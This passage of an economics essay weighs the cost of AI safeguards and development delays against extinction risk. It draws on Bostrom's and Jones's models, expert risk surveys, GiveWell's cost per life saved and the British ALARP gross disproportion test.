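| 50% | 10% | 9.4 | 11 | 6.7 | 8.4 |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| 80% | 10% | 14 | 16 | 11 | 13 |

Most of the best delays are shorter than 15 years, and at a 5% risk the best delay is zero. Fast progress shortens the wait because the work is done sooner. Very slow progress can make waiting pointless, but that result depends heavily on the assumptions. In the third row, where the risk is 50% and falls by only 1% a year, the best delay goes from zero to 29 years and back to zero as the assumptions change.

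The death rate in these models is also too high for short delays. A constant rate of 1 in 40 means that 2.5% of people, more than 200 million, die in the first year. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is 0.75% a year. The average living person has about 40 years left, but most deaths come late in that period. The models therefore overstate the loss of life from the first year's delay more than threefold. With the actual death rate, no discounting and 10% yearly progress, a short wait is worthwhile at any risk above about 6%, instead of 19%. The error shrinks for longer delays, as the people now alive grow older.

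Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence but before they deploy it widely, because researchers can then study the system itself. In his models, it is often best to pause for months or a few years at that point, and it can be worth speeding up development beforehand to reach that point sooner. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also models safety tests, with a launch soon after good results and a longer wait after bad ones.

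### Faster growth and longer lives

Before his 2025 model of safety spending, Charles Jones studied when society should go ahead with AI that speeds up economic growth but might kill everyone (*The AI Dilemma*, 2024). In the 2023 working paper version, *The A.I. Dilemma*, consumption without AI grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. AI raises growth to 10% but brings a one-time risk of extinction at the start. The table gives the highest risk worth taking.

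| Risk aversion | AI raises growth only | AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

With a risk aversion of 2 or 3, growth alone justifies little risk, because people who are already well off gain less and less from extra consumption. Even infinite consumption would raise the 4.9% only to 7.1%. Longer life is different because lower mortality and lower extinction risk are, in Jones's words, "in the same units". Someone who escapes cancer and someone who escapes an AI catastrophe both gain years of life.

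Most of the 29% comes from the lower death rate. Jones discounts at a net rate of 1% a year, so a steady life with a 1% yearly death rate is worth 1/0.02, or 50 years. At a death rate of 0.5%, it is worth 1/0.015, or about 67 years. Risking the first life to get the second is worthwhile if the chance of losing it is below 25%, even without any gain in consumption.

His totals include people not yet born, but he would get the same numbers if nobody were born and living people discounted their own future at 1%. For living people, the numbers may even be too low, because a 1% death rate implies a century of remaining life. If people instead have 40 years left, halving the death rate justifies a 36% risk on its own.

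In this model, concern for future generations can justify taking more risk. When Jones lowers the discount rate so that later people count for more, the acceptable risk rises above 90%, because they would live longer too. But the only options in that calculation are to use AI now or never use it. Jones notes that it may be best to wait as long as the risk can still be lowered. Future generations would lose little from a wait if the longer lives arrive eventually.

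Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, adds the option of a pause. His AI brings 30% growth and a 1% extinction risk for every year that it runs, and a six-month pause cuts that yearly risk by a twentieth or a tenth. The pause raises welfare only when people keep gaining a good deal from extra consumption, and even then only with a low discount rate or the larger cut in risk. Its best result is a gain of 3.3% in the value of the future, compared with losses of around 0.4% in less favourable cases. These examples leave out longer lives, which would make the pause more costly. (In August 2025 Houlden corrected a separate calculation of the best length of pause, which had missed some cases where pausing was worthwhile.)

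### Would everyone live longer?

No evidence yet supports a life expectancy of 1,400 years, or even a halved death rate. Superintelligence might find treatments quickly, but testing them and getting them to billions of people would take longer. Bostrom makes this point about AI systems just short of superintelligence. He considers 1,400 years conservative because it assumes no decline in accidents and other causes of death among the young. That is fair if medicine can stop ageing, but his case for launching superintelligence at very high risks depends on medicine doing so.

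Ordinary medical progress also weakens the case for haste. Bostrom imagines a treatment, available within five years, that slows age-related decline by 90%. A 50-year wait for superintelligence would then expose people to about the same risk of death as a wait of under ten years does now. He considers such breakthroughs more plausible if superintelligence is several decades away, so he treats them as a variation on the main model and does not assign them a probability.

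The gains may not reach everyone, either. Suppose only one person in 100 gets the 1,400 years and the rest gain nothing. Average life expectancy after a successful launch would then be about 54 years, so launching would still raise the average at any extinction risk below 25%. But 99% of people would bear that risk without benefiting. Bostrom sets aside most questions about who would benefit in his paper.

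Bostrom considers differences in age and health. If success adds 20 years, a person with ten years left gains from a launch at any risk below 67%, while a person with 60 years left gains only below 25%. The old, the ill and the poor therefore have more reason to want an early launch, and giving priority to the worst off shortens the best delay. Some people think that anyone who reaches 70 has already had a full life, which would favour the young and a longer wait. Bostrom answers that a life seems complete by then mainly because old age now brings illness and loss. In one study he cites, over two thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or more would give up at most one month of a year of life in exchange for excellent health.

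### Humanity's survival and consent

In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom finds the paper reckless. He objects that it leaves out future generations and pays little attention to what living people want. He expects most people would not accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000.

The first complaint is awkward for anyone who relies on present-generation accounting. An analyst who leaves out future generations when arguing for safety spending can't consistently count them when the same accounting favours developing AI faster. The analyst can still count what living people want for humanity's future, as altruistic willingness to pay.

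Bostrom includes people's concern for living relatives and thinks its effects roughly cancel out, since people who love their children have a reason to wait and people who love their parents have a reason to hurry. This doesn't cover the wish for humanity to survive. Suppose each person considers the end of humanity as bad as losing another 40 years of their own life. If success adds 20 years, the highest risk worth taking falls from 33% to 20%. If it brings 1,400 years, the highest risk falls only from 97% to 94%. The wish for humanity to survive can therefore change whether a risk is worth taking when the medical gain is modest, but a large enough assumed gain outweighs it.

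In discussions of the paper, Bostrom has said that he doesn't claim this viewpoint is right overall, and that he sees it as one part of a fuller moral view. He also argues that governments care even less about people in the distant future than about the living. When asked about concern for humanity's survival, he said it needed a separate analysis, which he had put off. That is reasonable in philosophy, but a government acting on the first analysis can't assume that the second would support the same policy.

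Haggstrom's other main objection is that Bostrom never mentions consent. Surgeons ask before they operate, even when surgery would clearly raise a patient's life expectancy. Haggstrom accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, and asks instead for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom has replied that an analysis can inform a patient's choice without taking it away, and can be useful whoever decides. This answers the complaint about the analysis, but a developer who launched because of the analysis would still impose the risk on people who never agreed.

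Critics have also pointed to a footnote in which Bostrom allows the extinction probability to stand for the expected share of people who die. A launch certain to kill 97 of every 100 people would then be acceptable under the simple model, because 1,400 years for each of the other three would raise the average from 40 years to 42. Nearly everyone would find that monstrous, and a 97% chance of killing everyone seems even worse, since there might be no survivors to carry on.

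Bostrom replied that actively killing people may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even if the expected results are the same. He also pointed out that the certain killing leaves people with far more unequal lives. He is right that nobody should judge the whole paper by its simplest model, but large risks can be optimal in the later models too. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by 5% a year and no discounting, the best time to launch is after about nine years, when the risk of killing everyone is still 32%.

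### Spending on safety is not the same as delay

The arguments for haste count against delay, but not against spending more on safety while development continues at the same speed. If a developer hires more safety researchers or protects its systems better against theft, any new medicine can still arrive on the same day. It then saves the same lives with or without the spending, so those lives don't affect whether the spending is worthwhile.

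The hope of longer lives makes spending to reduce extinction risk more valuable, because extinction would prevent those longer lives too. For someone with 40 years left, removing one percentage point of extinction risk adds 0.4 expected years. If success with AI would give her 1,400 years, it adds 14. At a 3% discount rate, the value rises only by a factor of about 1.8, but that is still a reason to spend more.

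Spending on safety can also delay AI. Researchers who move to safety work might otherwise have sped up development, and a month of testing before release is a month's delay. An analyst should therefore count the time each safeguard takes as well as the money. A delay may also cost the developer revenue, which is a separate loss. But delaying a product doesn't always delay medical advances, because a developer could let medical researchers use the system under supervision before the general release.

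### What a year's delay costs and saves

Suppose launching AI now carries a 10% risk of extinction, and another year of safety work would cut that risk to 9%. Suppose also that AI medicine, if it succeeds, would eventually prevent half of all deaths, and that delaying the launch by a year delays the medicine by a year.

1. The delay lowers the risk of extinction by one percentage point. With 8.3 billion people alive, that prevents 83 million expected deaths.
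2. People go without the new medicine for one more year. It would have saved half of the 62 million who die in a year, or 31 million.
3. The medicine arrives only if AI doesn't kill everyone first, so the expected loss is about 28 million lives.

The one-year delay prevents about three times as many deaths as it causes. If every life counts equally, this comparison doesn't depend on the value of a statistical life, because there are deaths on both sides. A slow rollout doesn't eliminate the deaths caused by the delay, since every stage still happens a year later.

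The answer changes if the initial risk is lower. At 2%, removing a tenth of the risk prevents 17 million expected deaths, while the delay leads to about 30 million deaths. But most people who die in a given year are old, and ordinary medicine might give them ten more years, whereas an average person killed in an extinction would lose more than 30. If we count years of life, the delay saves about 540 million and loses about 300 million, so it is still worthwhile.

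The table gives the break-even risk reduction for a one-year delay, assuming that extinction would eliminate 270 billion years of life, as in the earlier estimate. It leaves out the correction in step 3.

| Share of deaths AI medicine would prevent | Lives lost through a year's delay | Break-even, counting lives | Break-even, counting years (ten for each life saved) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 62 million | 0.75 points | 0.23 points |
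| Half | 31 million | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| A tenth | 6.2 million | 0.075 | 0.023 |
| A hundredth | 0.62 million | 0.0075 | 0.0023 |

If medicine could stop ageing, saving an 80-year-old would add as many years of life as saving a child, and the column that counts lives would be the better guide. If medicine only improved existing treatments somewhat, the bottom rows and the last column would be more accurate, and even a small reduction in risk would justify a year's wait.

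Nobody knows how much risk a year's delay would remove, and a badly managed one might remove none. Bostrom warns that a pause could drive the work into secret or military programmes, or let computing power build up and make progress more explosive when it resumes. A pause could also come before researchers have the systems they most need to study, or turn into a permanent ban. He sees fewer of these dangers when a leading developer uses part of its lead for extra precautions, since that needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up. But if the rival launches on the date it had planned, the leader's extra year doesn't delay the medicine, and it lowers the risk only if the rival adopts what the leader learned.

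## How much risk must an AI safeguard remove to be worth its cost?

At $10 million a life, a $100 million safeguard pays for itself if it prevents ten expected deaths. Extinction would kill 8.3 billion people, so the safeguard has to lower its probability by only 10 ÷ 8.3 billion, or 1.2 in a billion. With no discounting and everyone killed, the earlier break-even formula shortens to

break-even Δp = C ÷ (N × V)

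where *C* is the cost, *V* the value of a life and *N* the number of people who count. The next table applies this to everyone alive and to the 340 million people in the United States.

| Cost | Expected deaths it must prevent | Break-even, whole world | Break-even, United States only |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 10 | 1.2 in a billion | 2.9 in 100 million |
| $1 billion | 100 | 1.2 in 100 million | 2.9 in ten million |
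| $10 billion | 1,000 | 1.2 in ten million | 2.9 in a million |
| $100 billion | 10,000 | 1.2 in a million | 2.9 in 100,000 |
| $1 trillion | 100,000 | 1.2 in 100,000 | 2.9 in 10,000 |

These thresholds apply if the benefit is immediate. A ten-year delay roughly doubles them at a discount rate of 7%. Scaling the value of a life to income makes the worldwide thresholds about six times higher.

### What safeguards cost

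Suppose a developer hires 200 more safety researchers, each costing $500,000 a year including computing. To justify the total of $100 million a year, they must lower the probability of extinction by 1.2 in a billion each year. At the same rate, having 50 specialists spend two extra months testing a model costs about $4 million, which would require a reduction of 5 in 100 billion. These costs are assumptions, but even if they were ten times higher, the first threshold would rise only to 1.2 in 100 million.

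Delaying a release looks much more expensive, although this estimate uses the developer's lost revenue, which is a poor measure of the cost to society. A developer with annual revenue of $60 billion, another assumed figure, takes in $5 billion a month. If a one-month delay cost society that much, it would have to reduce the risk by 6 in 100 million to be worth it.

A customer might be willing to pay $100 for a month of the new model, which he values at $150 and which costs $60 to provide. If the delay leaves him with nothing comparable, society loses $90 (his $50 gain plus the developer's $40 profit). If he instead buys a rival's model with the same price and running cost that is worth $140 to him, society loses only $10. The developer loses $100 in revenue in both cases, but in the second the rival earns the $40 profit.

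A developer also keeps selling its existing models during a delay, and some customers wait a month to buy, so a full month's revenue probably overstates the sales it would lose. That figure could still understate the loss to customers if they have no good substitute, because it leaves out any value they get beyond the price they pay.

Delays to medical treatments could matter far more than lost revenue. If a one-month delay held back treatments that would prevent one death in 100 worldwide, about 52,000 more people would die. To save as many lives as it lost, the delay would have to remove 6 in a million of risk, a hundred times the reduction needed to justify the lost revenue. Delaying one commercial model would rarely set medicine back by a month, since other developers would continue their work, but a pause across the whole industry might.

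### How large is the risk to begin with?

A safeguard can't remove more risk than there is. The table gives the share of the extinction risk that a safeguard must remove to break even, counting the benefit to everyone now alive.

| Cost | If the risk is 10% | If it is 1% | If it is 0.01% | If it is 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 1 part in 83 million | 1 part in 8.3 million | 1 part in 83,000 | 1 part in 830 |
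| $10 billion | 1 part in 830,000 | 1 part in 83,000 | 1 part in 830 | 12% |
| $1 trillion | 1 part in 8,300 | 1 part in 830 | 12% | more than all of it |

AI Impacts, a research group, published its fourth survey of AI researchers in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, up from 5% in 2023. The mean was 18.3%. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, about a tenth of the people replied, and the analysis included 1,580 of them. Researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the journals and conferences AI Impacts used to build its list. The answers date from December 2024, more than 18 months before publication.

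Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports that a quarter of the researchers put the risk at 1% or less and a quarter put it at 25% or more. This disagreement hardly matters for a cheap safeguard. One that costs $100 million breaks even by removing 1 part in 8.3 million of a 1% risk, or 1 part in 207 million of a 25% risk. Few people who think a safeguard works at all would expect it to remove a smaller share than either.

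A commenter on Hanania's article notes that some optimistic forecasts presumably assume governments will restrict the technology. Such a forecast is not an argument against restrictions, because its low estimate of risk already includes their benefit.

According to its *FAQ*, AI Impacts checks whether wording affects the answers by randomly giving each respondent one of three versions of the extinction question, one of which covers only the next hundred years. In 2023 the median answer to each version was either 5% or 10%. This is reassuring about small changes in wording, but all three versions ask about extinction and disempowerment together.

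Wording has a much larger effect on answers about timing. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation instead, the date moved to 2098. The difference matters a great deal when counting only the lives of people now alive, because most of them will have died of other causes by 2098. A 10% risk that falls mainly in the next century threatens far fewer of them than a 10% risk in the 2040s.

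The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 on the probability that AI directly causes a catastrophe in which more than 10% of people die within five years. The median expert puts this probability at 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100 if AI progress is slow, and at 1% and 10% if AI matches or surpasses the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks by 2030.

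An extinction that took less than five years would also meet this definition, so the panel's probability of sudden extinction can't be higher than these figures and is presumably lower. To break even, a safeguard against a catastrophe that killed exactly 10% of people would have to remove ten times as much probability as a safeguard against extinction.

For extinction itself, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of roughly 3% this century from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* says that few participants changed their minds, even though the organisers paid people for persuading others. Those who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear weapons, so their answers may partly reflect their general outlook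 more than evidence about AI. Participants who were best at predicting one another's views gave lower estimates for every risk. They may have been better judges, but nobody can check their extinction forecasts against outcomes, as one can with weather forecasts.

Individual experts are no more certain. The International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, calling a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate". He also said, "Nobody knows how to estimate it." In a newer survey on policy, more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development, according to Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, but that view is compatible with almost any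 of the probabilities above.

### Could anyone show a reduction this small?

No test can directly measure a reduction of 1.2 in a billion. If a system passes *n* independent trials without a failure, statisticians can be about 95% confident that its failure rate is below 3 ÷ *n*. Lowering that limit to 1.2 in a billion would take 2.5 billion trials, and every trial would have to resemble the real danger. Growiec and Prettner also argue that there is no room for trial and error, since people can't correct a system that has already taken control.

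An analyst can instead break the reduction into steps and look for evidence on each one. Suppose there is a 1-in-100,000 chance that thieves will steal a powerful model and cause extinction with it, and better security would stop one in ten such thefts. The security then lowers the risk of extinction by one in a million, which is worth $83 billion. The developer can test the one-in-ten estimate by hiring people to attack its systems. The 1-in-100,000 estimate is still a judgment, but the security would be worth $100 million even if that estimate were 800 times too high.

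Researchers have applied this approach most fully to biological weapons. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 top general forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert's baseline estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.25% if AI let half of non-experts make a living influenza virus. The estimate fell back to 0.4% if AI companies also took measures against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions) and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

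The safeguards therefore remove about 0.85 percentage points of risk a year. With 100,000 deaths, the smallest number that counts, this prevents 850 expected deaths a year and is worth $8.5 billion. That figure doesn't assume any chance of extinction. Reaching 0.4% requires both measures, so the developers can't claim all of the reduction, but even a hundredth of it is worth $85 million a year. The estimate also assumes that AI has given non-experts a dangerous ability, which it may not have done.

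Experiments can inform part of such a forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* covers a randomised trial by Active Site that tested how access to AI models affected people's laboratory work. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Their estimates moved closer together after they also saw one another's forecasts. They expected that if a future trial found a fivefold improvement from AI, the probability of an outbreak would be about twice as high.

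That last answer is useful because it roughly converts a laboratory result into a risk. A safeguard that prevented a fivefold improvement in skill would halve the risk of an outbreak, which would otherwise double from 0.3% to 0.6% a year. Preventing that increase is worth at least $3 billion a year. The experiment can measure the improvement in skill, but the estimate that risk would double comes from people's opinions. Still, this is much better evidence than a single guess about extinction.

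Saeri and colleagues give the broadest estimates of what safeguards might achieve. They asked 272 experts to compare two futures up to 2030, one in which governments and organisations carry on as they do now and one in which they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" against AI risks. On average, the experts put the probability of catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities at 21.5% in the first future and 12% in the second. Their average for misaligned AI was 8 percentage points lower in the second future, at 9%.

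These answers are hard to turn into a dollar value. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy and privacy. Lowering the risk by 8 percentage points is worth $800 billion if the catastrophe is a million deaths, but only $8 billion if it is a $100 billion loss. Saeri and colleagues also left the mitigations undefined, partly because they worried that naming a share of GDP would influence the answers. Different experts may have imagined very different policies, so the cost of the 8-point reduction is unknown. The highest estimates may also have fallen more only because they had the most room to fall.

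The results at least suggest that experts think safeguards are of some use. Jones made an assumption about how effective spending would be, whereas the Delphi panel's answers, though rough, come from people who were thinking about particular dangers.

Smaller accidents could provide better evidence. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. A $100 million safeguard pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a $100 billion accident by 0.1 percentage points. That is nearly a million times the reduction in extinction risk that would justify the same cost, but insurers and regulators could eventually check it against records of accidents and near misses.

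### When a safeguard might raise the risk

All the extinction calculations multiply the risk reduction by $83 quadrillion, which favors a safeguard only if it lowers the risk. A safeguard that raises the risk by one in a billion does $83 million of harm, in addition to its cost. Placing a higher value on the loss of humanity makes that harm larger.

Sometimes people don't know whether a safeguard will lower or raise the risk. Suppose it has a 70% chance of lowering the risk by one in a million and a 30% chance of raising it by three in a million. It will probably help, but on average it raises the risk by 0.2 in a million and does about $17 billion of harm. An analyst who would justify spending $100 million by a one-in-a-billion reduction in risk has to give equal weight to a possible increase of the same size.

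A safeguard could increase risk by giving false assurance. Suppose a new system has a 1% chance of causing extinction if its developer releases it without supervision. Close supervision would prevent four fifths of those disasters, leaving a risk of 0.2%. The developer then buys a test that detects half of all dangerous systems, and it abandons any system that fails. If it drops supervision because a system passes, the risk is 0.5%, more than twice the risk with supervision alone. If it keeps the supervision, the risk falls to 0.1%.

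A safeguard can also move development elsewhere. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the 272-expert study, says that a developer that slows down for safety puts itself at a competitive disadvantage, and that rules in one country might leave the world at risk if other countries don't follow. The risk could increase, rather than just remain, if the work moves to less careful developers.

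Suppose all development takes place in a country where it carries a 1% risk of extinction. A new rule lowers that to 0.9%, but it drives a share *m* of the work to a country where the risk would be 2%. If the total risk is the average of the two, weighted by the amount of work, it becomes

0.9% × (1 − m) + 2% × m

This exceeds the original 1% once *m* is above about 9%, so the rule reduces the risk only if at least about 91% of the work stays. The calculation understates the benefit of rules that foreign developers must also follow, for example to sell their models in the same market.

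In June 2026, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's post. A measure like this could keep dangerous abilities away from some people who would misuse them, but it could also send foreign customers and their money to developers with weaker safeguards. An estimate of the risk removed that counts only the first effect will be too high.

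These possibilities don't show that safeguards usually backfire. The experts in the 272-person study put the chance of catastrophe from competition between developers at about 17% without new mitigations and 7% with them, so they evidently don't expect sensible measures to make the race worse. But the 7% figure averages over whatever policies they had in mind, so it doesn't show that any particular policy would help.

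### Cheaper ways to save lives

The break-even threshold uses the official value of a life, $10 million, but a donor could save a life for much less. The charity evaluator GiveWell (2021) estimates the cost at $3,500 to $5,500 per life across four programmes, which provide malaria nets, malaria medicine, vitamin A and payments that encourage parents to vaccinate their children. It last updated these estimates in November 2025.

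At $5,000 a life, $100 million would save 20,000 people. To save as many, a safeguard with the same budget would have to lower the risk of extinction by 20,000 ÷ 8.3 billion, or 2.4 in a million. That is 2,000 times the first threshold. Using GiveWell's range instead of $5,000 gives 2.2 to 3.4 in a million. The charities mostly help young children, so counting years of life instead of lives would raise the requirement. If each child gains 60 years and the average person alive has about 40 left, the safeguard has to lower the risk by about 3.6 in a million.

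Some safeguards could still pass this test. If the risk of extinction is 1%, a safeguard has to remove about 0.024% of it to save as many lives as the charities. Removing 0.1% of that risk would prevent 83,000 expected deaths, four times as many as the charities. But if the risk is 0.01%, the safeguard must remove 2.4% of it, which is a lot to expect from $100 million.

If an epidemic kills 100,000 people on average, the biological safeguards prevent 850 expected deaths a year. That is easily enough to justify $100 million a year at official values, but far fewer than the 20,000 lives the charities could save with the same money. To match the charities, the average epidemic would have to kill about 2.4 million people. Covid-19 killed more than 7 million, so an average that high isn't far-fetched.

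The comparison becomes less useful for larger budgets. GiveWell directed about $1.45 billion to its current top charities from 2009 to 2024 and estimates that this will save 340,000 lives. A $10 billion safeguard would cost almost seven times as much. Charities fund their best opportunities first, so the cost per life saved rises as they spend more. In a hypothetical malaria programme that GiveWell uses as an example, the first $1 million saves lives at $5,000 each and the next $2 million at $8,000 each. A cost of $5,000 per life is therefore not a safe assumption for $10 billion, let alone $1 trillion.

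A funder could, however, give $100 million to GiveWell's recommended charities instead. Coefficient Giving committed $175 million to them for 2026, on top of more than $1 billion it had already promised (*Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026*, 2025). A foundation that is choosing between these charities and an AI safeguard, and that cares equally about people everywhere, should use the stricter threshold. The official value of a life is irrelevant to its choice, because it can save more lives with the money than that value implies. The same is true of a government deciding how to spend a fixed foreign aid budget.

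The comparison with malaria nets is a much weaker objection to a rule that makes a developer pay for its own safety. If the government drops the rule, the money goes to shareholders or more computers rather than to nets. A critic could reply that the government should tax the developer and give the proceeds to charity. A government that valued everyone equally would have to take that proposal seriously, but it would also have to stop building most crash barriers at home, because they cost far more than $5,000 per life saved.

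There is also a difference between helping people and endangering them. A factory that poisons a river can't justify leaving the poison there by paying for malaria nets in another country, even if the nets save more lives than cleaning the water would.

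## Does the calculation support very large disproportion factors for frontier AI?

British safety law requires people who create a danger, such as employers, to take a precaution even if it costs more than its benefit is worth, unless the cost is grossly disproportionate. Under that rule, an AI developer might have to pay £10 billion for a safeguard that brings £1 billion of benefit. If AI might kill everyone, one could argue that a developer should be allowed to refuse a safeguard only when it costs hundreds or thousands of times its benefit.

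### Reasonable practicability

The rule comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about whether a mine owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. Lord Justice Asquith said that the owner must weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it, and may leave out a precaution only if the sacrifice would be grossly out of proportion to the risk. Lord Justice Tucker added that cost should count for less as the risk grows. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable", and engineers usually speak of keeping risks "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP.

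The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain, interprets the gross disproportion test as a deliberate bias towards safety. It has no formula for the disproportion factor. Its inspectors rely on rules of thumb that HSE gave to the public inquiry into Sizewell B, a nuclear power station, in the 1980s. These put the factor at up to 3 for risks to workers, about 2 for low risks to the public and about 10 for high ones.

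HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* applies the test to a chemical plant with a 1-in-100,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340. Over the plant's 25-year life, preventing the expected deaths and injuries is worth £9,283. HSE thinks a factor above 10 is unlikely even for an accident this bad, so the company might have to spend up to about £93,000 to eliminate the danger. A £50,000 device that did so would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but the company would have to buy it unless it could justify a factor below about 5.

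The checklist still values preventing a death at £1,336,800 in 2003 prices, and preventing a cancer death at twice that. HSE based the figure partly on the transport department's value for preventing a road death, which has since risen to around £2 million.

HSE ignores a company's size and finances when judging what the duty requires, so a struggling firm must meet the same standard as a rich one. This is consistent with the earlier point that a society can't pay more than it has, because the value of a life already reflects what people can afford. The rule only stops a firm with less money than its rivals from using that as a reason to expose people to more danger.

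### A one-in-a-million reduction in pounds

Suppose a safeguard lowers the risk of extinction by one in a million. It would prevent 69 expected deaths among the UK's 69 million people, a benefit worth about £140 million at £2 million a life. It would prevent 8,300 expected deaths among everyone alive, worth about £17 billion. The table shows the most a developer would have to spend on the safeguard.

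| Disproportion factor | Counting people in the UK | Counting everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | £140 million | £17 billion |
| 3 | £410 million | £50 billion |
| 10 | £1.4 billion | £170 billion |
| 100 | £14 billion | £1.7 trillion |

If the benefit arrives after ten years, HSE's discount rate of 1.5% for health and safety lowers the £140 million to about £120 million. Scaling the value of each life to local income would cut the worldwide figures to roughly a quarter of their size.

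The choice of whose lives to count affects the result far more than the choice of disproportion factor. Counting everyone alive instead of only people in Britain multiplies the benefit by 120, while the highest factor HSE cites multiplies it by 10. If this safeguard costs £1 billion and only British lives count, the cost is about seven times the benefit, so the developer could refuse it at a factor of 3 but not at 10. If everyone counts, the benefit is 17 times the cost, and the safeguard is justified even without a disproportion factor. HSE wrote its guidance mainly for accidents that stay within one country, so it is little help in deciding whose lives to count.

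### The number of lives is already in the benefit

At a disproportion factor of 1, the chemical company must spend up to £9,283 and the AI developer up to £17 billion. The developer's limit is almost two million times higher, mainly because far more people would die. Raising the factor because of the number of deaths would therefore count the same lives twice.

The mistake is easy to see if the factor rises in proportion to the death toll. HSE's factor of 10 for an explosion that kills 20 people would then become about 4 billion for extinction. A developer would have to spend up to £69 quintillion, over 700,000 years of world output, to lower the risk by one in a million. Choosing a factor of 100 "because the stakes are so high" is the same mistake on a smaller scale.

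HSE comes close to this itself, since it lets the factor rise with the size of the consequences as well as with their frequency. That is defensible only if the calculated benefit leaves out something about large accidents. Otherwise, a factor of 10 means paying up to £20 million to prevent one expected death from AI, while the government turns down road improvements that would prevent one for £3 million. *ALARP—What does it really mean?* describes this conflict between ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which supports a safety improvement only if it costs no more than its benefit, and some regulators, which require improvements that cost substantially more. The conflict is milder for a private developer, because the money it saved by spending less on safety would not go to road improvements.

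Unlike the death toll, the risk that each person already faces doesn't enter the benefit, which depends on how far the safeguard lowers that risk. A factor based on the existing risk therefore counts nothing twice. HSE's choice of a factor between 2 and 10 for the public depends on this risk. British regulators treat a yearly risk of death of one in a million as broadly acceptable for a member of the public. Ord's estimate for AI works out at about 1 in 1,000 a year, a thousand times higher, so on his figures AI would count as a high risk and a factor of about 10 would have a precedent.

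The reasons for the precedent may not apply to frontier AI. People who are more likely to die will pay more for a given reduction in risk, but a 1% chance of dying raises the amount by only about 1%. Fairness is a better reason in ordinary cases, because a family living beside a chemical plant bears a danger that other people don't. But an extinction risk falls on everyone alike, so nobody bears more than a fair share.

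### Uncertainty about the risk reduction

HSE says that a larger disproportion factor partly makes up for imprecise estimates, and that imprecision matters more when the risk is high. It also notes that estimates tend to be worst for rare accidents with severe consequences, a description that fits extinction better than almost anything else.

Suppose an analyst thinks a safeguard is equally likely to lower the risk by 0.1, 1 or 10 in a million. The middle value is 1, but the expected number of deaths prevented depends on the average, which is 3.7. An analyst who used the middle value would need to multiply the result by 3.7 to correct it. If the possibilities were 0.01, 1 and 100 in a million, the factor would be about 34. So uncertainty can produce a large factor, but only if the analyst started from the middle value. Applying a further factor to the average would count the uncertainty twice.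 The factor of 34 also depends almost entirely on the most optimistic guess, which usually has the least evidence behind it.

Uncertainty can also justify a lower figure. If a regulator compares 20 proposed safeguards and requires the ones with the highest estimated benefits, it will tend to pick those whose benefits are overestimated. And if a safeguard might raise the risk, its average effect may be harmful, and multiplying that effect by 10 would only make the estimated harm ten times larger.

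A more convincing reason is that the company makes the estimate. A developer that wants to avoid an expense can choose a low estimate of the benefit and a high estimate of the cost without lying. HSE warns that some inputs can vary by a factor of 3 or more, and says that a company has no compelling case for refusing a measure if the cost exceeds the benefit by less than that factor. A factor of about 3 therefore seems reasonable when the developer makes the estimate, and the inputs for AI surely vary more than those for a chemical plant. But the factor is less necessary if an independent body makes the estimate.

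Extinction is also irreversible, whereas a developer can drop an unnecessary safeguard next year. This favours acting early, but it affects the cost side of the comparison. A developer that tries a safeguard costing £100 million a year has committed only £100 million, and should compare that with the risk removed in the first year and what it learns about how well the safeguard works.

### Mass death and imposed risk

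HSE wants the factor to reflect the number of people who might die at once, because it believes society minds one accident that kills ten people more than ten accidents that kill one each. Most of the surveys described earlier found the opposite, although people did show more aversion to nuclear accidents. A planner can still decide that losing everyone is worse than the sum of the deaths. The formula for catastrophe aversion gave multiples of 1.7 and 3.2 on its milder settings, so a factor of 2 or 3 is a defensible judgment. Much larger multiples are possible in theory, but no evidence supports them.

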